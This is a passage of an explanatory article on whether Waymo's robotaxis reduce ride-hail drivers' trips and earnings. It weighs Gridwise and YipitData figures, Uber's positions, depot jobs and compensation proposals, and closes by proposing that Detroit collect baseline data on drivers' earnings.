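Gridwise compared human drivers in five robotaxi cities (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with drivers nationwide, using data from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. Trips per hour fell 5.32% in the robotaxi cities and 2.56% nationwide. Hourly pay before expenses fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco but rose about 2% nationwide.

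For a driver who gives 80 rides a week, the extra drop of 2.8 percentage points is about two rides, far less than the losses drivers describe. Some experienced drivers in Austin reported losing 30–40%, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, which also noted that Gridwise's data showed only a small decline in most robotaxi cities. Both accounts could be accurate, because a driver who works mainly inside Waymo's area could lose many fares while the regional average barely changes. The drivers who lose most are also the most likely to speak to reporters.

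Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* covers the two years to the second quarter of 2026. In San Francisco, the median price riders paid stayed at $16.95, but the amount ride-hail companies kept fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Across the five cities, average bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while other incentive payments fell by $0.23. Uber and Lyft may be giving up some income to keep drivers as Waymo grows. In Los Angeles, however, Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reported that drivers had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

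Quarterly earnings are also hard to interpret, because they can rise if the remaining drivers work longer hours or if the lowest earners quit. Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in those cities. The evidence is therefore consistent with some harm to drivers, but it doesn't establish how much of that harm Waymo caused.

### Uber's two positions

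Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said that human drivers are "making more money" in Atlanta and Austin, where Uber offers Waymo rides through its own app. He also said that Uber is recruiting fewer drivers there, partly to protect drivers' earnings. Uber says that drivers' incomes have fallen in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo competes with it directly. Realtid's *Ubers helomvändning*, a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, reports that Uber is now working with unions to slow the spread of robotaxis. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of trips during a three-year pilot.

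Uber has an interest in both claims, since a robotaxi company with its own app doesn't need Uber. But the distinction may matter for Detroit, where Waymo plans to use its own app. If it does, Uber would have no say in how many Waymos compete with its drivers, and could only adjust its recruitment, fees and bonuses.

### New trips or lost fares

A Waymo ride takes no fare from a human driver if the passenger would otherwise have stayed at home. The best available evidence on this comes from receipts that the data company YipitData collected in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix. Its *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared 268 Uber customers who began using Waymo's app in late 2025 with 9,493 who never did. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8% among Waymo's customers and 13.2% among the others. Total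 ride-hail trips, including Waymo's, rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person among Waymo's customers and fell from 12.9 to 11.4 among the others.

If Waymo's customers had cut back as much as everyone else, they would have taken about 20 rides, so roughly five of the 25 they took may have been new. But the comparison has a serious weakness, because people chose whether to try Waymo, and those who did were already much heavier Uber users. Perhaps they had started going out more, and would have taken the extra rides with Uber if Waymo had not existed.

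Waymo also responds to concerns about drivers by citing safety and access. During the dispute in Minneapolis over a rule requiring a person in every car, driver Said Mohamed said thousands would lose their jobs and the rest would wait longer for each trip. A resident added that the losses would fall heavily on immigrants. Waymo cited the nearly 500 people killed on Minnesota's roads in 2024 and the needs of women and disabled passengers, according to CBS News' *Proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require drivers in autonomous vehicles*. Fewer injuries would be a large benefit, but mostly to people other than the drivers. The argument over compensation matters because safer streets would not make up for a driver losing a third of their income.

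### The jobs Waymo creates

Driverless cars still need people to clean, charge, inspect and repair them. In Nashville, Lyft's fleet company, Flexdrive, does this for Waymo. Lyft says it is adding more than 70 full-time jobs there this year, and that current or former Lyft drivers have taken half of the depot jobs filled so far. Chauncy Thompson, who switched from driving to depot work, prefers the regular hours. Jonathan Baines, who drove for over a decade, misses talking to passengers but likes the new work more. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) points out that Lyft arranged the interviews with both men. Less contented workers may therefore not have been interviewed.

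Landymore also argues that such jobs are few compared with those they replace, because one robotaxi can do the work of several drivers. Waymo's cars currently average only about 18 rides a day, close to one long shift for a driver who completes two trips an hour, but the new jobs would still be few by comparison. If Waymo had 200 cars in Detroit, each giving 18 rides a day, they would provide 3,600 rides, equal to 225 eight-hour shifts at 16 rides each. Even if half of those rides were new rather than taken from paid drivers, the cars would replace about 110 shifts a day. A depot the size of Nashville's would employ about 70 people, who would not necessarily be drivers who had lost work.

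Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. The Atlanta union's proposed fee would raise $13 million to $26 million a year if it applied to every Waymo ride in the country, at 500,000 rides a week. If the fund is a single payment, it would equal about one year of revenue from that fee. The state's bar on local charges prevents Detroit from imposing such a fee on Waymo's network before 2028.

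### Detroit's missing baseline

There appear to be no published figures for how many people drive for Uber and Lyft in Detroit or what they earn, and no local drivers' union seems to have commented on Waymo. The United Auto Workers has taken a position on Chinese-built vehicles, but that dispute is about factory jobs. Drivers in Detroit may be less organized than those in Atlanta, or they may not yet have noticed a competitor that carries only its own employees.

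Now is a good time to start collecting data on drivers' earnings, because the cars are not yet taking fares. The city or a university could ask a few hundred drivers to share their weekly statements, along with their hours, trips, expenses and the neighborhoods where they work. Repeating the survey after the public opening, in Detroit and in a similar city without robotaxis, would show whether drivers who work downtown lose more than those elsewhere. The survey would also have to follow drivers who quit, because average earnings among those who remain could rise even as others lose their livelihoods.
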